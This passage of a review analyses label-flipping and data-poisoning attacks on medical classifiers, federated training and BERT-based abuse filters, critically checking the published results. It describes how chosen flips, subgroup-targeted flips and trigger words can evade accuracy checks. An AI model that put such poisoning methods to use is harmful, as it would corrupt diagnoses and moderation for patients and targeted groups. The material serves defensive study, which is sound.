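No published attack finds the most harmful flips with certainty. There are more than 7 × 10³⁰ ways to choose 20 labels out of 300, and Xiao, Xiao and Eckert gave up an exhaustive search after a month on a 12-core computer. The figures for chosen flips therefore show the harm done by particular search shortcuts, and a better shortcut might do more. For a rough idea of the scale, *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, by Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, cites a theoretical result that an adversary who flips a share η of the labels can force an error of at least 2η in the worst case, the same doubling as in Diochnos's example. At η = 0.2 this gives 40%, close to the 40.8% error on one of the artificial patterns.

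On the other hand, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues assume that the attacker has perfect knowledge of the training data and the system under attack, and leave attackers with less knowledge to future work. Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu make the same assumption in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (2018), and call it unrealistic in practice but useful for estimating the worst case. A records clerk might know every diagnosis in a data set but not which classifier the hospital will train on it. Such an attacker would probably cause a loss somewhere between the figures for random and chosen flips. Deliberately mislabelling the obvious cases takes no knowledge of the classifier and does much more harm than random mislabelling.

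### Why training accuracy can hide chosen flips

Developers often check training accuracy, the share of training examples whose given label the classifier reproduces. Chang and colleagues found that random flips lower training accuracy and test accuracy at about the same rate. Random errors follow no pattern, so a classifier cannot reproduce them without memorising each one. Developers can therefore treat low training accuracy as a warning.

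When an attacker chooses which labels to flip, training accuracy can stay high while accuracy on correctly labelled test data falls. The ALFA and Falfa attacks both tend to flip labels in patterns that a classifier can learn easily, such as relabelling a block of similar tumours from "malignant" to "benign". The poisoned data set then looks clean and easy to classify. On the yeast data, which were hard to classify even before the attack, training accuracy rose as the flip rate increased, which a developer might take as a sign of improvement.

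The sign of flipped diagnoses is a gap between a classifier's accuracy on its training labels and its accuracy on labels from a trustworthy source. A held-out test set won't reveal this gap if its labels come from the same corrupted source.

This kind of monitoring dates from early research on poisoning in medicine. In *Systematic Poisoning Attacks on and Defenses for Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Mozaffari-Kermani and colleagues (2015) tested attacks on six learning algorithms with five health-care data sets and proposed detecting them by tracking changes in several accuracy measures. Their attacks added malicious records to the training set without changing existing labels. An attacker must create plausible patients, which takes more work than editing a diagnosis but doesn't require permission to change existing records.

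Chang and colleagues also tested one attack that adds records, which allows a rough comparison with flipping labels. When the added records amounted to 10% of the Wisconsin training set, the classifier lost 5.3 points of accuracy on average, less than with either method that chose which labels to flip. The five runs varied so much (a standard deviation of 4.6 points, if that is what the reported spread represents) that the order could easily differ in another experiment.

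Tracking accuracy is of little use against targeted poisoning of a small group. *Data Poisoning Attacks in the Training Phase of Machine Learning Models*, a 2024 review by Srivastava, Kaushik and colleagues, uses the Wisconsin tumours to illustrate seventeen kinds of poisoning. They trained no classifiers and report no scores, so the examples are hypothetical. In one, the attacker picks malignant tumours with rare cell features and relabels them as benign, which would make a classifier miss those cancers in particular.

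### Correcting labels by their nearest neighbours

Wrong labels on obvious cases do the most harm to a support vector machine, but they also stand out, because a clearly benign tumour labelled "malignant" lies among other clearly benign tumours with correct labels. Paudice and colleagues built a defence on this observation. It works on the training set before anyone trains a classifier:

1. For each record, find the k other records with the most similar measurements. The method treats the measurements as coordinates and uses ordinary straight-line distance, though other distances are possible.
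2. Find the most common label among those k neighbours, and the share of them that carry it.
3. If this share reaches a threshold between 0.5 and 1, give the record the most common label. Otherwise keep its own.
4. If desired, repeat the whole procedure until no label changes.

With k = 10 and a threshold of 0.8, for instance, a record labelled "malignant" becomes "benign" if at least eight of its ten neighbours are labelled "benign"; otherwise it keeps its label.

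Paudice and colleagues tested the defence against chosen flips on the Wisconsin tumours, images of handwritten ones and sevens, and spam and non-spam emails. They used a linear classifier and repeated each experiment on ten random splits of the data, with 100 training examples each. Without the defence, flipping 20 of the 100 labels multiplied the average error by 2.8 for the tumours, 6.0 for the digits and 4.5 for the emails. With the defence, the error for the tumours and emails stayed close to its level with correct labels, and the error for the digits was only slightly higher. When no labels were flipped, the defence made the classifiers slightly worse, which Paudice and colleagues attribute to it changing some correct labels.

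These results are good, but less impressive than they look. The experimenters set the threshold to 0.5. With two classes, the most common label always covers at least half of the neighbours, so the condition in step 3 is always true and every record receives the majority label of its neighbours, whatever its own label was. The results therefore come from replacing the entire set of labels, not from changing a label only when the neighbours strongly disagree with it. When the experimenters raised the threshold, the defence became less effective.

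They also chose k by testing different values on another 100 examples that the attacker could not alter, so the defender had as many trustworthy labels as suspect ones. A hospital in that position could ignore the suspect records, train on the 100 good ones and expect about the same accuracy as before the attack. The defence would be more useful to a hospital with thousands of suspect records and a few dozen trustworthy ones, but the experiment did not test that case.

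In the tests on the Wisconsin tumours, larger values of k worked better when many labels were wrong, and smaller values worked slightly better when few or none were. A hospital rarely knows in advance how many of its labels are wrong.

### When the correction removes true diagnoses

The method assumes that patients with similar measurements have the same diagnosis, which is often false for rare forms of a disease. Suppose the training set contains five malignant tumours of an unusual type whose measurements look much like those of benign tumours. With k = 10, each has at most four malignant neighbours, the others of its type, and at least six benign ones. At a threshold of 0.5, the method therefore relabels all five as benign. In a training set of 100 with the Wisconsin proportions, that would be about one in seven of the malignant tumours.

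A threshold of 0.8 would preserve the labels of groups of four or five, while groups of three or fewer would still lose theirs. It would also correct fewer flipped labels. If 20% of labels are wrong and the errors are scattered evenly, a flipped record in a region of clear-cut cases has about a 97% chance of having at least six correctly labelled neighbours out of ten, but only a 68% chance of having at least eight. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 would therefore leave about a third of such flips uncorrected.

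Distance can make the problem worse, because a rare cancer may differ from a benign tumour in only one or two of the 30 measurements and so appear close to it. Measurements with large numerical values also contribute most of the distance unless the developer rescales them first.

Paudice and colleagues acknowledge that their method can change correct labels where the two classes overlap, but they expect this to do little harm because it should affect a similar share of both classes. That is reasonable if the overlap is symmetrical, but not for groups of patients who mostly turn out to be healthy. If 30% of a group of diabetes patients are truly ill, and each record's nine nearest neighbours come from that group, most of the neighbours will be "healthy" about 90% of the time. Of every 100 such patients, the method would change about 27 of the 30 "ill" labels to "healthy" and only about 7 of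 the 70 "healthy" labels to "ill".

The correction changes no decisions at the default cutoff of 0.5, because a well-fitted classifier would have called these patients healthy anyway. But their scores drop from 0.30 to about 0.10. A clinic that used a cutoff of 0.2, because missing diabetes is worse than ordering an unnecessary blood test, would have sent all of them for testing before the correction and none afterwards. Paudice and colleagues judged the defence by accuracy at the default cutoff, which would not show this difference.

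If an attacker relabels every malignant tumour in one region of the feature space, each one's neighbours are mislabelled too, so the method leaves all the labels unchanged. Paudice and colleagues mention that coordinated flips need more advanced techniques. Confident learning compares labels with out-of-fold predictions instead of neighbours, but it relies on the remaining labels in much the same way.

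In Srivastava and colleagues' example, the attacker changes the labels of malignant tumours with rare features to "benign". The nearest-neighbour defence can make the same changes to a data set that nobody has tampered with. A hospital can avoid this by using the method only to list suspicious records and asking a pathologist to decide the label of each, which would not take long in a data set of a few hundred tumours.

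## Wrong labels in chest X-rays and other clinical recordings

The classifiers for breast-cancer and diabetes records use at most a few dozen numbers per patient. An X-ray, a tissue slide or a heart recording contains far more, and developers usually classify such data with deep neural networks, which are large enough to memorise individual wrong labels. Experiments have produced conflicting results on how much this matters. One team reported damage from 2% wrong labels, while another found almost none after a program had mislabelled a quarter of one hospital's slides.

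### X-rays from two hospitals and two public collections

Before 2020, researchers commonly believed that deep networks tolerate a great deal of label noise, partly because of experiments on 28-pixel-wide images of handwritten digits. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks in Labeling Noise*, tested this belief on chest X-rays.

Their cleanest data were 15,783 X-rays from two South Korean hospitals, 7,103 of them normal and 8,680 abnormal. A chest radiologist with more than 20 years of experience had re-read every image, using the patient's nearest CT scan for confirmation. The researchers also drew samples with the same numbers of normal and abnormal images from two public collections, NIH and CheXpert, whose labels came from programs that analysed radiology reports. They flipped between 1% and 32% of all training labels at random,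 in both directions, then trained a 121-layer network from scratch to distinguish normal X-rays from abnormal ones. They left the validation and test labels unchanged.

The table shows how far the AUC fell compared with the network trained on unflipped labels, with the reported P value in brackets. A minus sign means the AUC rose.

| Labels flipped, share of whole training set | Hospital data | NIH | CheXpert |
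|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.080 (.08) | −0.012 (.74) | −0.005 (.91) |
| 2% | 0.097 (.04) | −0.020 (.58) | 0.003 (.99) |
| 4% | 0.107 (.02) | −0.041 (.24) | 0.005 (.90) |
| 8% | 0.118 (.007) | 0.031 (.37) | 0.048 (.86) |
| 16% | 0.197 (<.001) | 0.014 (.68) | 0.022 (.94) |
| 32% | 0.176 (<.001) | 0.111 (<.001) | 0.028 (<.001) |

Jang and colleagues conclude that the network is extremely sensitive to wrong labels, because the drop in AUC on the hospital data became statistically significant when 2% of the labels were wrong. This is surprising, since random flips at this rate should leave the AUC of a well-fitted classifier unchanged. A real drop of 0.1 would have to come from memorisation or some other failure in training.

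The pattern of the losses suggests that chance played a large part. Flipping 1% of the labels produced a loss of 0.080, while flipping another seven percentage points added only 0.038. All six hospital figures use the same unflipped network as their baseline, so if that one training run went unusually well, all six losses would look too large. In the NIH column, the AUC rose by 0.041 with 4% of labels flipped. Wrong labels are unlikely to have helped, so this rise gives an idea of how much runs can vary. The P values are also hard to trust. For CheXpert, a loss of 0.048 has a P value of .86, while a smaller loss of 0.028 has one below .001, even though both use the same test set and baseline.

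The hospital losses are still large enough, and consistent enough in direction, to make some harm likely, but 2% is not a reliable estimate of where that harm starts. Jang and colleagues recommend repeated training runs and note that 20 passes through the data were sometimes too few.

One proposed explanation for the apparent robustness of the public data is that it already contained so many wrong labels that flipping a few more made little difference. A radiologist who re-read samples disagreed with about a third of the NIH labels and a fifth of the CheXpert labels. The hospital results give this explanation some support, since the AUC there was no lower with 32% of labels flipped than with 16%.

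Wrong labels in the public test sets would also make any damage look smaller. Suppose that a quarter of the test X-rays labelled "abnormal" are really normal, a quarter of those labelled "normal" are really abnormal, and these errors are unrelated to the network's scores. If A is the AUC against correct labels, the measured AUC is 0.5 + (1 − 0.25 − 0.25)(A − 0.5). A fall from 0.90 to 0.80 would then be measured as a fall from 0.70 to 0.65. The public results therefore provide little evidence that networks trained on such data are robust, as Jang and colleagues also concluded.

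Another weakness of the comparison is that "no finding" in a public collection doesn't always mean normal. A program can give that label to a report that says only "no interval change", even if the patient was already ill at the previous examination. It can also label an X-ray "no finding" when the abnormality isn't on the collection's list of diseases.

### Flips in one direction and in both

Jang and colleagues flipped labels in both directions, so their experiment cannot show whether direction matters. *Impact of Label Noise on the Learning Based Models* (Ding, Pereira and colleagues, 2022) compared the two directions on pulse recordings from photoplethysmography, the optical method that many wearable devices use. The task was to decide whether a 30-second recording was good enough to use. Annotators labelled a recording "good" only if it met three strict conditions, and about 70% of the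 recordings did.

The training set held 78,872 recordings from 3,764 intensive-care patients, and the test set held 2,683 from 13 other patients. Two of the four classifiers were deep networks, one using the raw signal (1D) and the other an image of its curve (2D). The other two, a support vector machine and XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, used measurements designed by experts. The experimenters flipped 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of labels. For one-sided flips, these rates are shares of one class, so the same rate means very different numbers of wrong labels. The table gives accuracy at the lowest and highest rates.

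| Flips | Share of the affected class or classes | Share of whole training set | 1D network | 2D network | Support vector machine | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, both directions | 10% | 10% | 96.8% | 97.2% | 91.8% | 94.9% |
| Good to bad | 10% | 7% | 96.8% | 96.6% | 94.3% | 96.0% |
| Bad to good | 10% | 3% | 97.1% | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.6% |
| Random, both directions | 50% | 50% | 73.3% | 76.7% | 61.4% | 71.8% |
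| Good to bad | 50% | 35% | 85.4% | 92.1% | 77.2% | 83.1% |
| Bad to good | 50% | 15% | 87.3% | 89.4% | 81.3% | 87.1% |

At a 10% flip rate, the direction of the flips has little effect on the two networks. Theory predicts this for a task that defines "good" so strictly, because one-sided flips at a rate below one half change the classifier's decision only in borderline cases.

The 50% rows are harder to interpret. Randomly flipping half the labels should reduce accuracy to 50% on average. A classifier that called every recording "good" would score 70% on this test set, but three of the four scored higher. Perhaps some of the chosen recordings kept their labels, or validation data with correct labels guided the networks' training. When half the labels in one class are flipped, even an obvious recording in that class gets a score of 0.5, exactly at the cutoff, so small random differences in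 training decide the result.

A better comparison uses the same number of flips in each direction. With 10,000 wrong labels, bad-to-good flips lowered the 1D network's accuracy by about 9 points more than the other two kinds did. Ding and colleagues suggest that such flips blur the strict definition of "good" and make an unbalanced training set even more unbalanced. Class size probably explains much of the difference, because 10,000 flips are 42% of the "bad" labels but only 18% of the "good" ones. By the formula for one-sided flips, that many bad-to-good flips would make the classifier call a recording bad only if its true probability of being bad was above 0.86. The same number of good-to-bad flips would raise the threshold for "good" only to 0.61.

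The direction of the flips matters in practice, mainly because it determines whether the larger or smaller class loses labels. In medicine the ill are usually the smaller class, so changing a given number of labels from "ill" to "healthy" moves the classifier's cutoff further than changing the same number the other way. The pulse recordings provide only modest evidence for this. A test comparing the two one-sided types of flip across all flip rates found no significant difference, and the 1D network unexpectedly improved when bad-to-good flips rose from 20% to 30%.

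When trained on correct labels, the 1D network gave almost every recording with any disturbance a score near zero for "good". When trained with 10% of labels flipped, it was still about 97% accurate, but its scores were much more scattered, especially after bad-to-good flips. A clinic that used the scores to decide which recordings to double-check would notice the flips sooner than one that used only the network's final answers.

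### Pathology slides labelled by a program

The best evidence that networks can tolerate realistic mistakes comes from colon pathology. *Unleashing the potential of digital pathology data by training computer-aided diagnosis models* (Marini, Marchesin and colleagues, 2022) used 3,769 slides from hospitals in Catania, Italy, and Nijmegen, the Netherlands. One program translated the pathologists' reports into English, and another used the translations to assign each slide up to five labels: cancer, high-grade dysplasia, low-grade dysplasia, hyperplastic polyp and normal. Experts labelled the same reports by hand. The researchers then trained the same kind of network on each set of labels.

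The program got at least one label wrong for 25% of the Catania slides and 15% of the Nijmegen slides. On 650 test slides with expert labels, the network trained on the program's labels reached a weighted F1 of 0.769, compared with 0.779 for the one trained on manual labels. The first network predicted 90.8% of individual labels correctly, and the second 91.2%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

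The flip rates are lower than they look, because each slide has five yes-or-no labels and counts as mislabelled if any of them is wrong. The error rate per label was 6.7% in Catania and 5.0% in Nijmegen. A classifier that never assigned any of the five labels would still get about 79% of them right on this test set, so F1 is more informative than the share of correct labels. F1 differed by only one point.

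The result is more impressive because the errors were not all random. In Catania, about a third of the slides that the program labelled "hyperplastic polyp" did not have one. Many of these mistakes occurred because a standard sentence about the edge of the removed tissue mentioned hyperplasia without referring to a polyp.

Marini and colleagues also compared the two networks on the mislabelled slides, which had been in the training and validation data. The network trained with the wrong labels had an F1 of 0.579 in Catania, against 0.599 for the other, and 0.571 against 0.627 in Nijmegen. Only the Nijmegen difference was significant. The wrong labels therefore did some damage, mostly too small to show in an average over all slides.

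### When a network tolerates wrong labels

A network might be trained on a large set of similar X-rays that all clearly show disease, 10% of which are labelled "healthy". During training, each example pulls the network's score towards its own label, 1 for disease or 0 for healthy, with a strength equal to the distance between the score and the label. At a score of 0.5, the correct labels easily outweigh the wrong ones. At 0.9, out of every ten labels, the nine correct ones each pull upwards with a strength of 0.1 and the wrong one pulls downwards with a strength of 0.9, so the pulls cancel.

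A network that classifies all of these patients as ill has in effect ignored the wrong labels. It can match its training labels more closely only by finding details that distinguish the mislabelled images from the others, such as the position of a marker on the film. Learning these details, which have nothing to do with the disease, is called memorisation. Whether a network memorises the wrong labels depends on its size, the amount of data and the length of training.

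In the pathology experiment, Marini and colleagues trained the main part of the network on unlabelled images and then froze it. They used the labels to train only a few small layers on top, which summarised each piece of a slide, classified it and weighted its contribution to the result. Such a network has less capacity to memorise individual slides.

Ding and colleagues attribute their deep networks' tolerance of wrong labels partly to opposing pulls cancelling out during training and partly to stopping early. They ended training once the validation error had not fallen for six passes in a row. Memorising one patient's wrong label doesn't help with other patients, so the validation error stops falling once the network is mostly memorising. The 18-layer 2D network was more tolerant than the 34-layer 1D network, and they suggest that a deeper network adapts more easily to the peculiarities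 of its training data. But the two networks also received different inputs, so depth may not be the reason.

If the network trained on hospital X-rays really did perform worse, early stopping was not enough to protect it. Jang and colleagues also kept the version with the lowest validation error, but they trained the whole network from scratch on fewer than 13,000 images of about a million pixels each. That gives a network many details to memorise and few patients to learn the disease from.

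None of these protections works against wrong labels that follow a pattern. If the wrong labels share a feature that the network can detect, such as the patient's age, it will learn them as readily as it learns the disease. Stopping early won't help if the validation labels contain the same pattern.

### Flips confined to one group of patients

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024) tested label flips of this kind on 26,684 chest X-rays labelled for signs of pneumonia. In each experiment, they chose one group by sex, age or both, and changed between 5% and 100% of its "pneumonia" labels to "no finding". They changed the validation labels in the same way but left the test labels correct.

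A network can often infer age and sex from a chest X-ray, so if wrong labels are concentrated in one group, it can learn a separate rule for that group. Suppose half of the pneumonia labels among patients under 20 are changed to "no pneumonia". A young patient with obvious pneumonia would then score 0.45 instead of 0.9, while an adult with equally clear signs would still score 0.9. A lower cutoff would correct this if every patient's score fell by half, but no single cutoff suits both groups when only the young patients' scores fall.

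The classifier missed a larger share of pneumonia patients in every group with enough data to judge. In the under-20s, this share rose significantly between 0% and 75% label flips, while the group's AUC and the overall results did not change significantly. The group makes up 6% of the training images, so even flipping all of its pneumonia labels would affect less than 6% of the training set.

The damage carried over to X-rays from other hospitals. Kulkarni and colleagues measured how quickly missed cases rose in the targeted group compared with all patients as the flip rate increased. For patients aged 60 to 80, this measure was 2.54 on the original collection, 2.45 on CheXpert and 2.41 on MIMIC, another large public collection. The problem would therefore persist when a hospital used a bought-in classifier on its own patients, but local testing could reveal it if the hospital looked at each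 age group separately.

Kulkarni and colleagues go too far in calling these attacks undetectable. They found that overall figures hardly change, but they tested no method of detection. The figures hardly change partly because misclassifying a group can't lower overall accuracy by more than the group's share of the test cases. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) reports the same pattern in a classifier of vehicle sounds. After labels were flipped from "truck" to "car" in 0.5% of the training set, the classifier labelled 96% of trucks as cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. The size of the effect needs confirming, because those 48 flips changed only about one truck label in six, well below the half needed in theory for clear-cut cases.

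Even separate figures for each group can mislead. With correct labels, the network missed a smaller share of pneumonia cases among the under-20s than among all patients. The under-20s' miss rate was still 4 percentage points below the overall rate after half of their labels had been flipped, and it was higher, by 5 points, only at 75%. A hospital that checked whether the network did worse on young patients than on average would not have detected the flipped labels at 50%. A better test is to compare the network's results for the group with earlier results for the same group, using labels from a trustworthy source.

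Some of the more detailed results are less certain. Women appeared more vulnerable than men with the main network, but less vulnerable with two other types of network. The under-20s were the most vulnerable age group with all three networks.

### Looking for flips in a network's explanations

If the test labels can't be trusted, a developer might instead examine how a network reaches its answers. Explanation methods estimate which parts of an image most influenced a score and usually show them as a heat map. A network trained on flipped labels may rely on different areas from one trained on correct labels, even when the two give similar answers.

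Some early work uses this idea to detect poisoned medical classifiers. In one test on chest X-rays, researchers turned the explanations into numerical features and trained a second classifier to distinguish networks trained on flipped labels from clean ones. It achieved an AUC of 0.86. *Using XAI Techniques to Detect Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks on Healthcare Applications* (2025) also proposes using explanations to detect targeted poisoning.

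An AUC of 0.86 is good enough for screening but far from proof. The test classifies whole networks, so a hospital that got a warning would still have to find the wrong labels. The second classifier also needs clean networks as training examples, and anyone with enough trustworthy labels to train them could use those labels to test the suspect network directly. The method would be most useful if a detector built at one institution worked on networks from another.

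### Training shared between hospitals

Privacy rules often prevent hospitals from pooling patient data. In federated learning, each hospital instead trains a copy of the classifier on its own records and sends only the updated parameters to a server, which averages them and returns the result for another round. The hospitals cannot inspect each other's labels, so a staff member who changed diagnoses at one hospital could affect the classifier at every hospital.

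The flip rate in shared training depends on the share of participants with flipped labels and the share of labels each of them flips. If all participants hold equal amounts of data, the overall rate is 20% whether 40% of them flip half their labels or 20% flip all of theirs. Bhatnagar, Chattanathan and colleagues (2024) varied both shares from 10% to 100% with seven types of model in *An Empirical Analysis of Federated Learning Models Subject to Label-Flipping Adversarial Attack*. The models differed in how well they withstood increases in each share, so the overall flip rate is not enough to predict the damage.

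Zahir-Ismail and Shukla (2025), in *Analyzing the vulnerabilities in Split Federated Learning*, tested label flipping on heart recordings. They used 26,490 samples of five types of heartbeat, half for training and half for testing, and divided the training half equally among five simulated participants. In split federated learning, each participant trains only the first layers of the network and the server trains the rest. The table gives the accuracy when participants trained the first three of the network's six main layers.

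| Participants with flipped labels | All their labels changed to one type | One type relabelled as another | One type relabelled as a very dissimilar one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| One of five | 75.0% | 87.4% | 79.8% |
| Two of five | 26.5% | 82.6% | 75.5% |

The collapse to 26.5% is worse than the flip rate would suggest. If the five participants had pooled their data, 60% of the labels would still have been untouched, and a well-fitted classifier would have recognised every clear-cut heartbeat. The collapse was probably worse because the server averages trained models rather than labels. A participant whose examples all have the same label can push its part of the network very far towards that label, which shifts the average more than if every label counted equally.

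The loss of accuracy also depended on where the network was divided. When participants trained only two layers, one bad participant reduced accuracy from 88.9% to 87.0%, compared with 75.0% in the table. Zahir-Ismail and Shukla infer that an attacker gains influence by controlling more layers. With two bad participants, the classifier failed under both divisions, and its accuracy fell to 33.9% under the shallower one.

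A hospital consortium would quickly notice an accuracy of 26.5%. Relabelling one type of heartbeat is more worrying, because a drop in accuracy from 88.9% to 87.4% could pass for ordinary variation even though recognition of that type got much worse. Planted triggers can be even harder to notice. In *Secure yet fragile*, a study of shared training on medical images, triggers worked on up to 100% of the test images containing them when training used ordinary averaging.

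Newer defences try to identify bad participants without seeing their data. *AntiFLipper* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) has each participant run a protected routine that tests the shared model on local data and reports a single accuracy figure. A participant with many flipped labels should report a low figure, because the model's predictions will often differ from those labels. The routine has to be protected because a dishonest participant could otherwise report a false figure.

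Rahman and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits and small photographs, including data divided unevenly between participants, but not on patient data. Hospitals differ in their equipment and patients, and *A robust and verifiable federated learning framework for preventing data poisonous threats* notes that such natural differences make malicious participants harder to spot. A children's hospital could report low accuracy only because the shared model had seen few children, while a general hospital would report almost the same accuracy as before if someone had flipped only the pneumonia labels of patients under 20.

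## Abusive-language classifiers poisoned against one group or for one comment

When Kulkarni and colleagues flipped pneumonia labels in a single age group, the classifier missed more pneumonia in that group. A similar attack on a content-moderation classifier could instead cause false positives. Changing "not abusive" to "abusive" on posts about a minority would teach the classifier to remove harmless posts about that minority. Another attacker might only want to get one particular abusive comment past the filter. Researchers have tried both attacks in the laboratory. The evidence for the group attack includes some doubtful figures, and the single-comment attack probably works much better on some comments than on others.

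### Harmless posts relabelled as abusive

In *FABLE*, Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) imagine a social media company that plants a spy at a rival. The spy can edit the rival's training data and knows what type of classifier it uses, but not the classifier's parameters. The spy randomly picks some of the harmless posts associated with a minority group, inserts a trigger word into each and changes the label to "abusive". This attack, also called FABLE, goes beyond label flipping because it alters the text as well as the label.

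Unlike the participants in Operation Google, a FABLE attacker must be able to change labels. That takes an insider, a dishonest contractor, or a platform that turns user reports into labels without checking them.

Liang and colleagues tested the attack on two public collections. Jigsaw Toxicity has 16,672 comments from the Civil Comments platform, 27.4% of them toxic. Each comment is associated with either Black or White people. Sexist Tweets has 6,883 tweets, 17.4% of them sexist, and each tweet is associated with either women or men. The paper's examples suggest that the group depends on whom a post mentions rather than who wrote it. The researchers used 60% of each collection for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, and averaged results over five repetitions.

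The attacks targeted three classifiers. The first used BERT, a language model that turns a text into a list of numbers, and a small neural network that classified the text from those numbers. The second replaced BERT with HateBERT, a version trained further on abusive Reddit comments. The third used BERT with debiasing, a training method meant to make the classifier treat both groups alike.

### What the fairness gaps measure

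Accuracy doesn't measure whether a classifier treats one group worse than another, so Liang and colleagues also used two fairness gaps. The gap in flagged posts (demographic parity difference) is the difference between the groups in the share of posts that the classifier calls abusive. If it flags 30% of posts about one group and 20% about the other, the gap is 10 percentage points. The gap in sensitivity (equal opportunity difference) is the difference between the groups in the share of truly abusive posts that the classifier finds.

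The table shows each measure before and after the attack.

| Data | Classifier | Accuracy | Gap in flagged posts (points) | Gap in sensitivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw | BERT | 73.6% → 65.2% | 1.5 → 2.0 | 1.7 → 2.0 |
| Jigsaw | HateBERT | 75.9% → 66.0% | 1.7 → 2.5 | 1.9 → 2.7 |
| Jigsaw | BERT with debiasing | 72.7% → 64.9% | 1.1 → 10.3 | 1.5 → 11.9 |
| Tweets | BERT | 89.0% → 83.8% | 6.6 → 8.3 | 11.5 → 19.5 |
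| Tweets | HateBERT | 89.6% → 83.9% | 7.3 → 12.7 | 12.9 → 15.5 |
| Tweets | BERT with debiasing | 87.3% → 75.2% | 10.8 → 19.2 | 10.1 → 16.5 |

Accuracy fell by 5 to 12 points in all six cases, far more than it varied between repetitions. But the classifiers were not very good to begin with. Since 27.4% of the Jigsaw comments are toxic, a program that always answered "not toxic" would be right 72.6% of the time. The clean BERT classifier beat that by one point, and the clean debiased one by 0.1 points.

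Accuracy and F1 together show more clearly what the attack did. If F1 refers to the toxic class, it equals twice the number of toxic comments found, divided by that doubled number plus all the errors. With an accuracy of 73.6% and an F1 of 0.44, the clean BERT classifier must have found about 38% of the toxic comments and raised about 93 false alarms per 1,000 comments. After the attack, it still found about 38% but raised about 179 false alarms per 1,000, which is roughly what one would expect from flipping labels to "abusive".

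However, the attack increased false alarms by similar amounts for comments about Black people and comments about White people, rather than mainly for the target group. BERT flagged about 20% of all Jigsaw comments before the attack and 28% afterwards, while the gap between the groups grew only from 1.5 to 2.0 points.

Such a small change in the gap could easily be due to chance. The test set holds about 3,334 Jigsaw comments. Even if these are split equally between the groups, the gap has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so a classifier that treated both groups alike would often show a gap of 1.5. In an earlier version of the work, *Beyond Detection*, Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) report a standard deviation of only 0.1 to 0.2 points over the five repetitions. This looks much more precise, presumably because all five used the same test comments, so the spread reflects only variation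 in training.

The gap in sensitivity is even less certain, because only truly abusive posts count towards it. About 240 tweets in the test set are sexist. If each group had 120 of them, the standard error would be more than 6 points, so BERT's rise from 11.5 to 19.5 points is suggestive at best.

### The debiased classifier

The best evidence that the attack can separate the groups comes from the debiased classifier on the Jigsaw comments, where the gap in flagged posts rose from 1.1 to 10.3 points, too large a rise to be explained by chance. This is surprising because Liang and colleagues included debiasing as a possible defence. The usual version of this method trains a second program to guess the group from the classifier's output and penalises the classifier when the guesses succeed, which pushes it to flag both groups equally often.

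Liang and colleagues expect the attack to make the classifier flag comments about the minority more often. Their results do not show this, because both gaps are absolute values and so don't indicate which group is flagged more often. With debiasing, the classifier could even flag comments about the minority less often when they lack the trigger. Suppose a tenth of the training comments about the minority contain the trigger and the classifier learns to flag all of them. If debiasing makes it flag 30% of the training comments about each group, then among every 100 comments about the minority it flags the 10 with the trigger and only 20 of the other 90 (22%).

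New comments contain no trigger, so this classifier would flag 22% of comments about the minority and 30% of comments about the majority. The 8-point gap would be close to the one in the experiment, but the main effects would be more false alarms on comments about the majority and more missed abuse of the minority. Reporting the share of harmless comments flagged in each group would have shown which of these happened.

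A classifier can also have a small fairness gap when it is barely working. In one comparison, Liang and colleagues relabelled toxic comments about both groups as harmless, and the classifier then found only 1.8% of toxic comments. Its gap in flagged comments was 0.3 points, the smallest of the eight attacks compared, and its accuracy was 72.3%, almost the same as that of the clean debiased classifier. A platform that monitored only accuracy and this gap would have missed the failure, but measuring sensitivity within each group would have revealed it.

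The same comparison shows that comments about the majority are also worth checking. Relabelling harmless comments about the minority as toxic produced a gap of 11.2 points, and relabelling toxic comments about the majority as harmless produced a gap of 9.1. The gap was only 2.7 points when harmless comments about the majority were relabelled as toxic, and 3.6 when toxic comments about the minority were relabelled as harmless. This makes sense if comments about the minority were already labelled toxic somewhat more often, because the first two kinds of relabelling add to that difference, while the other two have to cancel it first.

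### Figures that do not fit together

Some of the published numbers are hard to accept as they stand. The clean HateBERT classifier has an F1 of 0.93 on the tweets, but its accuracy of 89.6% means about 104 errors per 1,000 tweets, and only 174 of every 1,000 tweets are sexist. F1 for the sexist class is highest if the classifier finds all 174 and every error is a false alarm:

2 × 174 / (2 × 174 + 104) = 0.77

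The 0.93 is close to what F1 would be for the "not sexist" class, so the paper may have mixed two measures. Two rival attacks on the same classifier also have F1 figures above their ceilings. The apparent drop in F1 from 0.93 to 0.62 under FABLE is therefore not good evidence of damage, although the fall in accuracy may well be real.

The figures for the debiased classifier also changed between versions. In 2023, Liang and colleagues reported an accuracy of 70.7% and a gap of 11.2 points after the attack on the Jigsaw comments. The 2025 version reports 64.9% and 10.3 points without explaining the change. Both versions give the same figures for the clean classifier and for the five rival attacks they have in common. Three of those five attacks lowered accuracy more than FABLE did according to the old figure, but none did according to the new one. The 2025 version's comparison of eight attacks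 still uses the old figures.

A new run with different settings could explain the discrepancy, but the old figures imply that the attack made moderation more lenient overall, while the new ones imply that it made moderation harsher. By the same arithmetic as for BERT, the clean debiased classifier flagged about 264 of every 1,000 comments. The old accuracy and the 25% sensitivity in the comparison of eight attacks imply that the attacked classifier flagged about 156, while the new accuracy and F1 imply about 309.

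### What the trigger adds

An ordinary backdoor affects only inputs that contain the trigger. FABLE alters only the training data, so the test posts presumably contained no trigger, yet the classifiers did much worse on them. Liang and colleagues suggest that the triggers act as noise here. They do not report how often adding the trigger to a harmless post makes the classifier flag it, which is the usual test of a backdoor.

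In theory, the trigger should even protect ordinary posts. Without one, a classifier trained on many harmless posts about a minority labelled "abusive" can fit those labels only by becoming more likely to flag similar posts. With a trigger, it can learn to link the wrong labels to the trigger word instead. Flipping labels without a trigger might therefore do more harm to ordinary posts than FABLE does, but Liang and colleagues did not test their attack without the trigger.

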